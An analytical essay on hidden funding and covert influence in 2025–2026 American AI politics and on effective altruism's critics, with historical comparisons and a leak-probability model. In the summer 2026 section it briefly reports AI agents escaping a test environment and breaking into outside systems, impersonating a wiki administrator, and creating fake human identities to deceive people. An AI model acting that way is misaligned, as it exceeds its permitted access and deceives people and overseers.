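Leading the Future, which opposes rules that it thinks would unduly constrain AI development, was more open about its election money because it is a super PAC, and the FEC publishes its donors. Koltai puts its receipts at $125 million and its spending at about $52 million. That spending includes $20 million each to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and American Mission, its Republican counterpart. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders together gave $50 million, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes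 regulation*.

The published names did not make clear whose interests the donations represented. OpenAI said that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had helped set up the group, though he said he was no longer involved in running it. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, quotes Dave Kasten, a Washington policy strategist, as saying that congressional offices routinely described Leading the Future's wishes as what "OpenAI wants".

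Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs issue advertisements for a national AI law that would override state laws. Transformer thinks the group almost certainly has other donors, whom it does not have to name. In June, its executive director, Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denied funding the group. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman, or he may have revealed that OpenAI was a donor. Outsiders cannot check, because Build American AI does not publish its donors.

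Leading the Future also faces a complaint about where its money went, rather than who gave it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an *Intercept* report that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this violated federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer the *Intercept*'s request for comment.

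The AI safety side hid more about its election donors than the industry side did. This may have helped it, because Public First Action could campaign against named billionaires while its own rich supporters remained unnamed. The group's organisers attributed a surge of donations to anger at the industry's spending. Both networks bought influence on a scale most groups cannot match. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals, including Anthropic's gifts, and calls for stronger disclosure rules and limits on such spending.

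### Advertisements that left out AI

The two networks also hid their aims from many voters. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that advertisements from both networks often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which praised a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's committees did the same in Texas, backing a Republican and a Democrat with opposite messages about Trump.

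Such advertisements are legal and common. They gave little hint of the committee's interest in AI, though voters could discover it by searching for the committee's name. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, the networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written a state law on AI safety. Bores once worked for the data company Palantir, and attack advertisements accused him of profiting from its surveillance work for immigration authorities. Bores said he had quit over that work. Spitfire News noted that a co-founder of Palantir was helping to pay for the attack advertisements.

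Bores lost in June, but he later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Voters seem to have reacted mostly to data centres, job losses and the size of the spending, so their reaction is weak evidence that they were punishing concealment.

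### Paid creators

Both sides also paid people with large online audiences to promote their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* shows why this appealed to AI safety groups. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had received just over 8,000 views in total for its own channel's videos in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. An episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

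The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 projects through a programme with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output during that time to deal with AI's effects on society.

These groups talked to reporters about the payments, and the Institute put its budget on a public application form. The creators also kept some independence. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", a line that a sponsor worried about extinction would be unlikely to script. A fellowship is harder to declare on screen than sponsorship of a single episode, because a viewer who watches one video about AI and office work may not know that the presenter had a quota to fill.

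Build American AI's campaign was more secretive. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Lorenz learned of the campaign's aim when one agency offered her the work. A staff member there said it was to shift public debate subtly. Experiments on hidden sponsors suggest what such a campaign risks if its audience learns who the sponsor is, but most of the TikTok audience probably never saw the *WIRED* article.

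According to Obsolete, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, also found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. Obsolete also reports that Johnston and Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who feared AI, while "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Altman's property.

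People associated with Leading the Future have blamed that kind of language for the attacks on Altman. If Build American AI was behind "John Doomer", its allies were condemning AI safety campaigners for rhetoric that their own side had paid for. A reported connection does not establish who wrote or approved the posts, and the earlier episode shows how easily a campaign can use a contractor to distance itself from the work.

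## The 2025 and 2026 campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. A week later, a memo circulating in the White House claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline". These critics relied mostly on facts that effective altruists had published themselves, such as grants, job histories and forum posts, and rarely distinguished them from the few facts that had been withheld.

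### From "infiltration" to a "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The charge of infiltration did not start with Trump's allies. The verb was already in the headline of Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a left-leaning finance blog's response to *Politico*'s report on the Horizon fellows. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* complained instead that the movement drew people in with global poverty and kept them for "AI doomerism". A donor who joined to buy malaria nets might well feel misled. But effective altruists debated the change in public. For example, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a forum post based on a memo for the movement's Meta Coordination Forum, proposes "the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most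 intellectual work.)

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to the attorney general about foreign influence on American AI rules. He suggested that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, might have needed to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the US for foreign principals to disclose it. The Centre published its research under its own name, so the dispute was about whether it should have registered. Cruz's letter did not establish that it had broken the law.

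Roytburg (2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The sum is believable, since Coefficient Giving alone committed about half that much to AI safety in 2024 and 2025. But the funder publishes most of its grants, and Americans had other reasons to distrust AI, including fears for their jobs and privacy.

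Other critics looked at the press. The *Washington Examiner* article "Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue" reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was paying reporters' salaries at *Bloomberg*, *Time*, *The Guardian* and other outlets. The center's funders included Open Philanthropy and three others with strong ties to effective altruism. As with Horizon, this connection was easy to miss. The *Examiner* said the donors were paying to "insert reporters" into newsrooms, although the newsrooms had agreed to host them.

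By April 2026, industry-backed super PACs were accusing "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the AI safety movement's most influential donors, had both invested early in the company. Their investments created a conflict of interest, but they were public knowledge and do not show that either man funded AI safety work to help Anthropic.

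### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used the courts to look for hidden funding behind its critics. It was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to become a more conventional company. As part of that case it subpoenaed nonprofits that had opposed the plan, at least seven by NBC News's count. They included Encode, an advocacy group that had filed a brief on Musk's side, and the Midas Project, the industry watchdog.

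OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was coordinating or paying for the opposition. It had some reason to ask, since Musk had been a large early donor to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, and a public-interest campaign secretly funded by a rival would have been a front group. But Encode and the Midas Project said they had taken no money from him, and the subpoenas covered much more than donor lists. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had demanded the group's private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. The Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices it had talked to.

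A small nonprofit cannot easily afford to answer such a demand, even if it has nothing to hide. Some OpenAI employees publicly criticised the company's approach. A few months later, OpenAI's lawyers set up the child-safety coalition that did not mention OpenAI on its website.

### The summer of 2026

Some AI safety researchers were openly asking for a slowdown before events made it a national issue. On 9 July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed an essay that recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

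On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

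More incidents became public over the summer. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes agents that took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before disclosing it. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents created fake human identities to deceive people. Moody thinks "rogue" is a misleading word for software, but even a reader who agreed could find the behaviour alarming without being persuaded by effective altruists.

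### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned in a post on X that was viewed more than 115 million times. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

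Coxon did not allege hidden misconduct, though headlines called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what the race would lead it to do later. He had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was a committed "doomer" before he worked at an AI company. He points to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly received grants from effective altruist funds. He adds that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, but calls the exact figure "online gossip". He also notes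 that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, had long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

This is decent evidence that Coxon had been in contact with the movement and may have held his views for years. It does not show that anyone sent him to Anthropic or planned his exit, and 80,000 Hours gave its advice in public. Goertzel himself says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Still, readers who took Coxon for an ordinary engineer shocked by what he saw at work might have read the post differently if they had known his history.

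*AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, made the more damaging claim that Coxon had denied having outside help as his warnings spread, although a public relations firm was at work. If he knew about the firm when he made the denial, he actively concealed coordination. Hiring a publicist is ordinary, and admitting it would probably have done him little harm. Neither the firm's work nor the denial would prove that effective altruists staged the resignation, but they allowed opponents to talk about his honesty instead of AI.

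### The attacks of September

After the summer's incidents, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for slower AI development, as did Musk. Trump responded on 14 September that the robots would not take over. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

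The White House memo began circulating a week later. Axios reported that a Trump political adviser, whom it did not name and who did not work for the White House, had written it. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", named Dario Amodei as one of the people who built their network, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster once among the movement's largest donors. The adviser also listed abortion and veganism, without tying either to Amodei.

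Effective altruism was an easy target for this sort of politics. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left and three-quarters were white. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and months earlier a White House official had thought Amodei "a little too weird" to meet the president. Some Democrats also disliked the movement. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Axios that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

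Anthropic's leaders had been distancing themselves from effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, though her husband, Holden Karnofsky, is one of the movement's best-known advocates and now works at Anthropic. She may not think of herself as an effective altruist. Others in the field were also dropping the label. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a forum post, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". The post attributes this partly to their wanting broader political alliances than a niche ideology allows. Insiders could see this as outgrowing a label, but it helped critics present old, public connections as secrets they had uncovered.

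### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

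Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law even if their motives are good, so the companies had reason to be careful. But executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made an agreement, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. The subscribers would have a much stronger case if they found a private agreement. The companies were still sued, but because their leaders spoke openly, there is a public record of what each one proposed.

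### The *Stanford Review* investigation

The most detailed case for a conspiracy appeared on 29 October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face incident, the open letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article links to records for most of its factual claims, which makes them fairly easy to check.

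| Claim | Record behind it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Obernolte, who introduced bills two days after the disclosure, had taken donations from Anthropic | Bill texts, a press release and OpenSecrets' lists of contributors | A possible interest, but no coordination |
| Guidelight AI Standards and Encode supported *Pacing the Frontier* | The letter's own acknowledgement | Coordination, openly declared |
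| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, has long been involved in effective altruism | A forum profile dating from 2015 and a 2016 conference talk | Involvement in the movement, in public |
| Hedley worked for organisations with effective altruist funding | A LinkedIn page, a funder's archived grant list and a recipient's transparency page | Financial ties, disclosed |
| Steven Adler, who founded Guidelight, has ties to effective altruism and Anthropic | A past job and a federal record of a political donation | Acquaintance and a shared political preference |
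| Encode has funders close to effective altruism | Encode's own list of supporters | A financial tie, disclosed |

None of these records shows that anyone planned the campaign before the Hugging Face incident. The July essay would be better evidence that people already wanted a slowdown if its supporters had not given it to a reporter. OpenSecrets' lists combine money from a company's political committee with donations from its employees and owners, so a company's place on them does not show that its management chose to support a candidate.

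Several of the connections are weaker than they look. Wang notes that Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025, received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But the fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley became a director. Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a fellow effective altruist. Crawford is better known for promoting faster technological progress, and has written on the EA Forum about where his views differ from the movement's.

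Adler also gave money to Jobs and Democracy, one of Public First Action's super PACs. Wang says Anthropic is Public First Action's main funder, but most of the nonprofit's reported income came from other donors. Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which may explain their interest in a letter from AI company employees at least as well as their ties to effective altruism do.

The same method could be used against the *Stanford Review*. Peter Thiel co-founded both the newspaper and Palantir, and another Palantir co-founder helped pay for the attack advertisements against Alex Bores. These connections do not show that anyone in the AI industry ordered the article.

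Wang has a reasonable complaint about the letter. It credited the two nonprofits with "organizational support", which could mean either maintaining a website or drafting the text and recruiting the signatories, and it did not say who funded the nonprofits. But 1,300 employees chose to sign, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone misled them.

### The movement's reply, and critics who share its fears

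In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, treated the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement, because "people are curious to learn about us now". Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even though this sometimes meant that "the story doesn't get told". An attendee at the movement's New York conference in October denied that the movement was monolithic.

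Robinson also said that the movement was about more than AI, and that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. That may be true of the past, but Coefficient Giving has been increasing its AI safety spending quickly. The movement's lack of a spokesperson counts against there being a central command, but it also means that nobody can say with authority what the movement did or did not coordinate.

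People who fear advanced AI have made a nearly opposite criticism. Sacks believed that the movement was holding the AI industry back, but Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that it has grown too close to the AI companies to do so and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which critics of Humans First had treated as part of the effective altruist network, has warned in the same magazine about utilitarians at AI companies. Sacks's and Williams's objections are based on many of the same public ties, and more disclosure would not settle which is right.

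### Effects on opinion and policy

The campaign does not seem to have reduced public fear of AI. Forlini wrote in late September that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and cited the *Politico* poll in which most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. But a single poll cannot show a trend, and the attacks may have had no effect either way, since they came just after the agent incidents and Coxon's resignation. Robinson said his movement was "on an up right now", pointing to attendance at the New York conference, but interest in AI was also rising everywhere else.

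An effect on legislation is equally hard to find. Lieu and Obernolte introduced their bills nearly two months before the September attacks. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown, but his administration already opposed AI regulation because it feared falling behind China. The Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns in April, also before the attacks.

On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The results were a defeat for the industry, but they offer little evidence of how voters saw effective altruism, because opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water and air pollution.

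## How concealment was found out, what it cost, and whether it paid

The older secrets in these cases lasted a decade or more, and most of the recent ones lasted months. The table measures each duration from the start of the concealment until solid evidence first reached the public or the host organisation, even where nobody acted on it for years. The groups differed greatly in how much they hid. Militant's leaders denied having an organisation, whereas Horizon and its funder had published most of what critics later reported.

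| Group | What it hid | Time to exposure | Who exposed it | Who paid | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militant | Its organisation | 11 years | Labour's national agent, later a defector | Five editors in 1983; 219 expelled members by 1991 | Most of its members and, for some years, its power in Liverpool |
| Catholic Movement | Its existence and its plans for the party | 13 years | The party leader and the press | Its Victorian allies, the open Industrial Groups, the Labor Party, uninvolved Catholics | A breakaway party and a new organisation outside the Church |
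| CIA-funded groups | The source of their money | 14 years to the first report, 17 to the full story | A congressman, a former fundraiser, reporters | The groups and their former officers; few people at the CIA | 17 years of work |
| San Diego candidates | Their views and backers, from most voters | Soon after the 1990 vote | Local opponents and a national liberal group | Like-minded candidates in 1992 | Most of the seats, for a term |
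| Gülen movement | Its followers' allegiance | About 30 years | A taped sermon, a police chief, a former ally | Over 160,000 public employees, some with only slight ties | Organisations abroad |
| Horizon | Its main funder's share of its budget | About a year, and only in part | *Politico* | Nobody, as far as is known | Its whole programme |
| Humans First | Its founders' jobs and its startup loan | About two months | Its own organiser, when asked; a hostile newsletter | Two leaders, who left; its nonpartisan form | The group, relaunched as conservative |
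| OpenAI's child-safety coalition | Its founder and only funder | Under three months | A local news outlet | The coalition, which lost members | OpenAI's place in the debate |
| Public First Action | Most of its donors | Still hidden | Nobody | Nobody | About $24 million of election money from unnamed donors |

### How the secrets came out

Insiders supplied the evidence that was hardest to deny, but they were rarely close to the leadership. Michael Gregory, who took Militant's branch minutes to his MP, was a new recruit. Michael Wood, who told *Ramparts* about the CIA's money, was a fundraiser who had learned of it over lunch and then lost his job. Joe Bukowski joined the Movement's organisers to report on them. A group can choose its leaders carefully and still depend on the discretion of people outside the leadership.

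Secret plans can come out when the people who keep the papers change their loyalties. By 1975, Labour's national agent had Militant's 1974 plan for winning local parties. Santamaria's letter about transforming the Labor Party's leadership came out 30 years after he wrote it, through a former assistant to whom he had given his files.

Money is especially hard to hide because both the payer and the recipient have a record of it. The CIA swore student officers to secrecy, but accountants still attached a confidential list of donors to a public tax form. Records can also reveal how much donors gave without revealing who they are. Most of Public First Action's donors are unknown to outsiders, but reporters could use the super PACs' filings and the condition on Anthropic's gift to calculate how much those donors had given.

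Rivals have a reason to read such records. The researchers who helped to uncover the CIA's foundations worked for a body that union leaders had sponsored to investigate the political right. Politicians who benefit from a hidden network also learn enough to expose it later. H. V. Evatt asked the Movement for help before he denounced it, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan governed alongside Gülen's followers for a decade before he denounced them.

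These routes worked best together. The tax files backed up Wood's memo, and the memo showed how much the student association's leaders knew, which the files could not show.

### Who paid

Exposure led to punishment only when someone with power wanted it to. Labour made its first expulsions more than seven years after its national agent's dossier, while President Johnson accepted a ban on secret CIA support for American voluntary groups about six weeks after the *Ramparts* story.

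Expulsion and dismissal are the obvious penalties. Labour expelled few people, while the Turkish state dismissed thousands, partly because it had weaker evidence of who was a member and partly because it cared little about dismissing the wrong people.

New rules burdened groups that had hidden nothing. Labour asked every unaffiliated faction to disclose its accounts and membership for a register. The American rule of 1967 was narrower and probably did more good than harm, but it left honest groups working abroad without a source of public money until Congress created an open one 16 years later.

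Whether concealment was worthwhile depends on whose gains and losses one counts, because bystanders often suffered more than the people who had kept the secret. The Hobart conference abolished the Industrial Groups, many of whose members had no link to the Movement, and Labor then spent 17 more years out of national office. Student officers who had never heard of the CIA's money had to explain it. Meanwhile, the CIA's staff mostly kept their careers, Santamaria went on to run a new organisation, and OpenAI was writing to California's governor about child safety within five months of the coalition's exposure.

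### The efforts nobody found

All but one of these cases are on the list because somebody discovered the concealment. The list is missing secret campaigns that worked and stayed secret, and studying known scandals won't reveal them. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares the problem to judging toupees by the ones you notice, which are all bad. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there are.

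The omission makes concealment look riskier than it is. It may also make concealment look more harmful, because historians write about the Australian split and not about a discreet caucus that got its way and dissolved. The St Ermins Group, whose union leaders secretly helped to retake Labour's executive, came close to doing that.

The recent cases are also biased toward quick exposure, because slower ones have not had time to happen. If an AI campaign began in 2023 and stays hidden for as long as the Movement did, it will not come to light until 2036. The short times in the table are therefore weak evidence that campaigns can no longer stay hidden for long. Searchable company registrations, election filings and old forum posts have probably made exposure faster, but we cannot tell from the table by how much.

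An inquiry that can open all the files gives a fairer sample. The Church Committee, for example, reviewed foundation grants whether or not anyone had complained about them. Few political movements ever undergo such an inquiry.

### The odds of a leak

A simple formula shows how the risk grows with the number of people who know. Suppose that each of them has the same small chance, p, of giving the secret away in any one year. The chance that one person stays quiet for a year is 1 − p. For n people to stay quiet for t years, that has to happen nt times in a row, so the chance that at least one of them leaks is:

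1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If 300 people keep a secret for five years and each has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any given year, the chance of a leak is about 78%. If each person's yearly chance is 4.09 in a million, the chance of a leak is about 0.6%.

The second value comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), a study of whether scientists could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each one he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least one half. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gave the figure of 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee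 gave almost the same. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave 2.45 in 10,000, which is 60 times higher and would put the risk for 300 people over five years at about 31%.

Grimes deliberately chose the lowest figure, to be generous to the conspirators. The 30,000 people in the PRISM estimate are the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only one in a hundred had known, the same arithmetic would give about 4 in 10,000, and the 300 people would have a 46% chance of a leak. A low estimate makes sense for arguing that even very discreet conspirators could not have faked the moon landings, but a group that relied on it could underestimate the risk of its own secret getting out.

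Hagen objects that three cases are very few and that these three have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers even published their work in medical journals, so the study was hardly secret in the usual sense. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the whistleblowers in all three cases had discovered the wrongdoing rather than taken part in it, although Grimes's model is about conspirators who talk. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, since all three worked inside the institutions concerned. But the number of employees who might discover a secret has little to do with how many people the institution employs.

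The mathematics also had a flaw. Little Atoms, an online magazine, reported that several statisticians agreed it was wrong. In the original version, the chance that a secret had come out by a given date could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equation about five weeks later and said that his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. That defence is reasonable, but his formula still differs a little from the simpler one above because it caps expected leaks at one a year. In the first example, it would give 73% instead of 78%.

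Counting whole workforces makes p too low, while using only exposed secrets makes it too high. Grimes acknowledges the second error but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere outweigh it.

Militant provides a crude check from politics. Its membership grew from about 350 in early 1972 to 3,500 in late 1982, or roughly 17,000 member-years, and internal papers reached Labour officials or MPs at least three times in that period. This suggests around one leak a year per 6,000 members, or a 22% risk of a leak for 300 people over five years. The figure is rough because Militant is a case that was exposed, and because nobody knows how many of its papers went astray without consequence. Still, at Grimes's lowest rate, an organisation of 3,500 would expect only one leak every 70 years.

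The formula covers only the risk that people who know the secret will reveal it. Records and rivals add a separate risk, which members' loyalty does not reduce. If outsiders have a 5% chance each year of finding the evidence in tax files or company registrations, the risk over five years is 23% even if nobody talks. The CIA told very few students about its funding, but public paperwork still exposed it.

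Leaks are also unlikely to be independent of one another. People talk after quarrels, sackings and arrests, as former Gülenists did when they faced prison, so a group may go years without a leak and then have several at once. Leaks also don't always convince people or prompt them to act. Hagen notes that alleged confessions to famous conspiracies have often failed to convince anyone, and Labour's executive had good evidence about Militant for six years before it opened an inquiry.

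### When the risk is worth taking

Suppose that a group would gain G from a concealed campaign that nobody discovers, and lose L if somebody does discover it. An open campaign would bring a safe gain, O. If q is the chance of exposure, concealment is worth (1 − q)G − qL on average. It beats openness only if:

q < (G − O)/(G + L)

Nobody has measured these values for a real campaign, so as an illustration, let G = 10, O = 6 and L = 20. Concealment does better than openness only if the chance of exposure is below 4/30, or about 13%. If allied groups also lose 20 when the campaign is exposed, the limit falls to 4/50, or 8%. If half of the gain survives exposure, perhaps because a law has already passed, the limit rises to 4/25, or 16%, ignoring the allies' losses.

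At a leak rate of 0.1% per person a year, 28 people could keep a secret for five years and stay within the 13% limit, but only 16 could stay within the 8% limit. At Grimes's lowest rate, about 7,000 people could stay within the 13% limit, so anyone free to choose the leak rate can use this kind of calculation to justify almost anything. The risk from records is harder to dismiss, because a 5% yearly chance of discovery through paperwork is enough to exceed all three limits over five years.

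The limit also depends heavily on how much an open campaign would achieve. If it would do nearly as well as a covert one (O = 9), the limit drops to 3%. If it would achieve nothing, the limit is 33%. The San Diego candidates were probably closer to the second case, at least with voters who disliked their views. OpenAI was closer to the first, because it had already announced its ballot measure jointly with a respected children's group and had little need for a coalition that left out its name.

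A secret is less likely to leak if it has to be kept only briefly. If each of the same 300 people has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak in a month is only about 2.5%, and a month may be all that a candidate needs before polling day. Coady argues that an exposed conspiracy has not necessarily failed, since many need to stay hidden only until they have achieved their aim. But a political group usually wants to remain in politics afterwards, and its opponents can keep looking for what it hid.

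By this measure, Militant's concealment was probably worthwhile for about 20 years. Labour's rules left it almost no open way to operate inside the party, so O was close to zero. It gained thousands of members, seats in Parliament and great influence over a city council before it lost nearly all of its standing in the party. The Movement had a better open alternative in the union elections, and its larger plan to remake the Labor Party helped destroy its position there. The CIA's concealment looks worthwhile if one counts only the agency's staff and the 17 years of work, but much less so if one includes the groups it funded.

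That gap is a problem for any movement of many organisations, because an organisation that ignores its allies' losses will accept a 13% risk when the movement as a whole should refuse anything above 8%.

### Experiments on hidden sponsors

In several small-scale experiments, a message did better when its audience did not know who was behind it. Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Online political adverts*, showed British voters real Facebook adverts on climate change, sex education and shipbuilding, and varied only whether the apparent sender was Labour, the Conservatives or an unfamiliar group. In the main test, 404 Labour and Conservative supporters rated the adverts for interest and trust and said whether they would click on them. They responded better to an advert attributed to the unfamiliar group than to the same advert attributed to the party they opposed, but best when it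 was attributed to their own party.

One of the adverts originally came from Keep Britain Afloat, a group linked to a trade union and, through the union, to Labour. Conservative supporters trusted the advert about as much under that name as under their own party's. This was not true of the climate advert, so a neutral name does not always help.

A follow-up with 1,108 people kept the unfamiliar groups' branding and put the true sponsor in small print, as British law now requires. Naming a party there had little effect, though people trusted an advert slightly more when the small print named only the unfamiliar group than when it named the party they opposed. A disclosure can evidently satisfy the law without informing most readers, as OpenAI's name at the bottom of a flyer did.

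American studies of attack advertisements found similar results. According to Stafford and colleagues, the political scientists Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in 2015 that viewers considered an unfamiliar group more credible and trustworthy than a candidate who ran the same kind of advertisement. Dowling and Wichowsky's *Attacks without consequence?* (2015) found in three experiments that candidates benefit when a party attacks their opponent for them, and benefit more when an outside group does.

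An attack advertisement may be less effective once viewers learn that its sponsor is hiding its donors. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) varied what people learned about the interests behind such an advertisement. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), the 1,213 participants watched a real advertisement against Robin Carnahan, a Democratic Senate candidate in Missouri in 2010. Some then saw a list of the sponsor's five largest donors, and others read a news article about the sponsor. The list made the advertisement less effective, but an article naming the same donors did not. An article saying that the donors were secret reduced the advertisement's effectiveness the most.

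The break-even calculation assumes that ranking, with undiscovered secrecy best for the sponsor, openness second and exposure worst. But a later experiment did not reproduce it. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) recruited 2,020 people online to watch an advertisement in which a fictional group, USA Forward, attacked a fictional state senator. For some viewers, the closing disclaimer said that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors". This barely weakened the advertisement.

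Naming four large donors had somewhat more effect. Viewers who were given the names were more willing to vote for the senator than those told that the donors were secret. They also gave USA Forward its lowest ratings, which suggests that naming the donors hurt the group more than admitting to secrecy did, though the differences in those ratings were small and uncertain. The researchers suggest that a few words in a disclaimer may be too subtle for most viewers. News stories about secret donors present the secrecy as a scandal, while people who see a disclaimer have to work that out for themselves.

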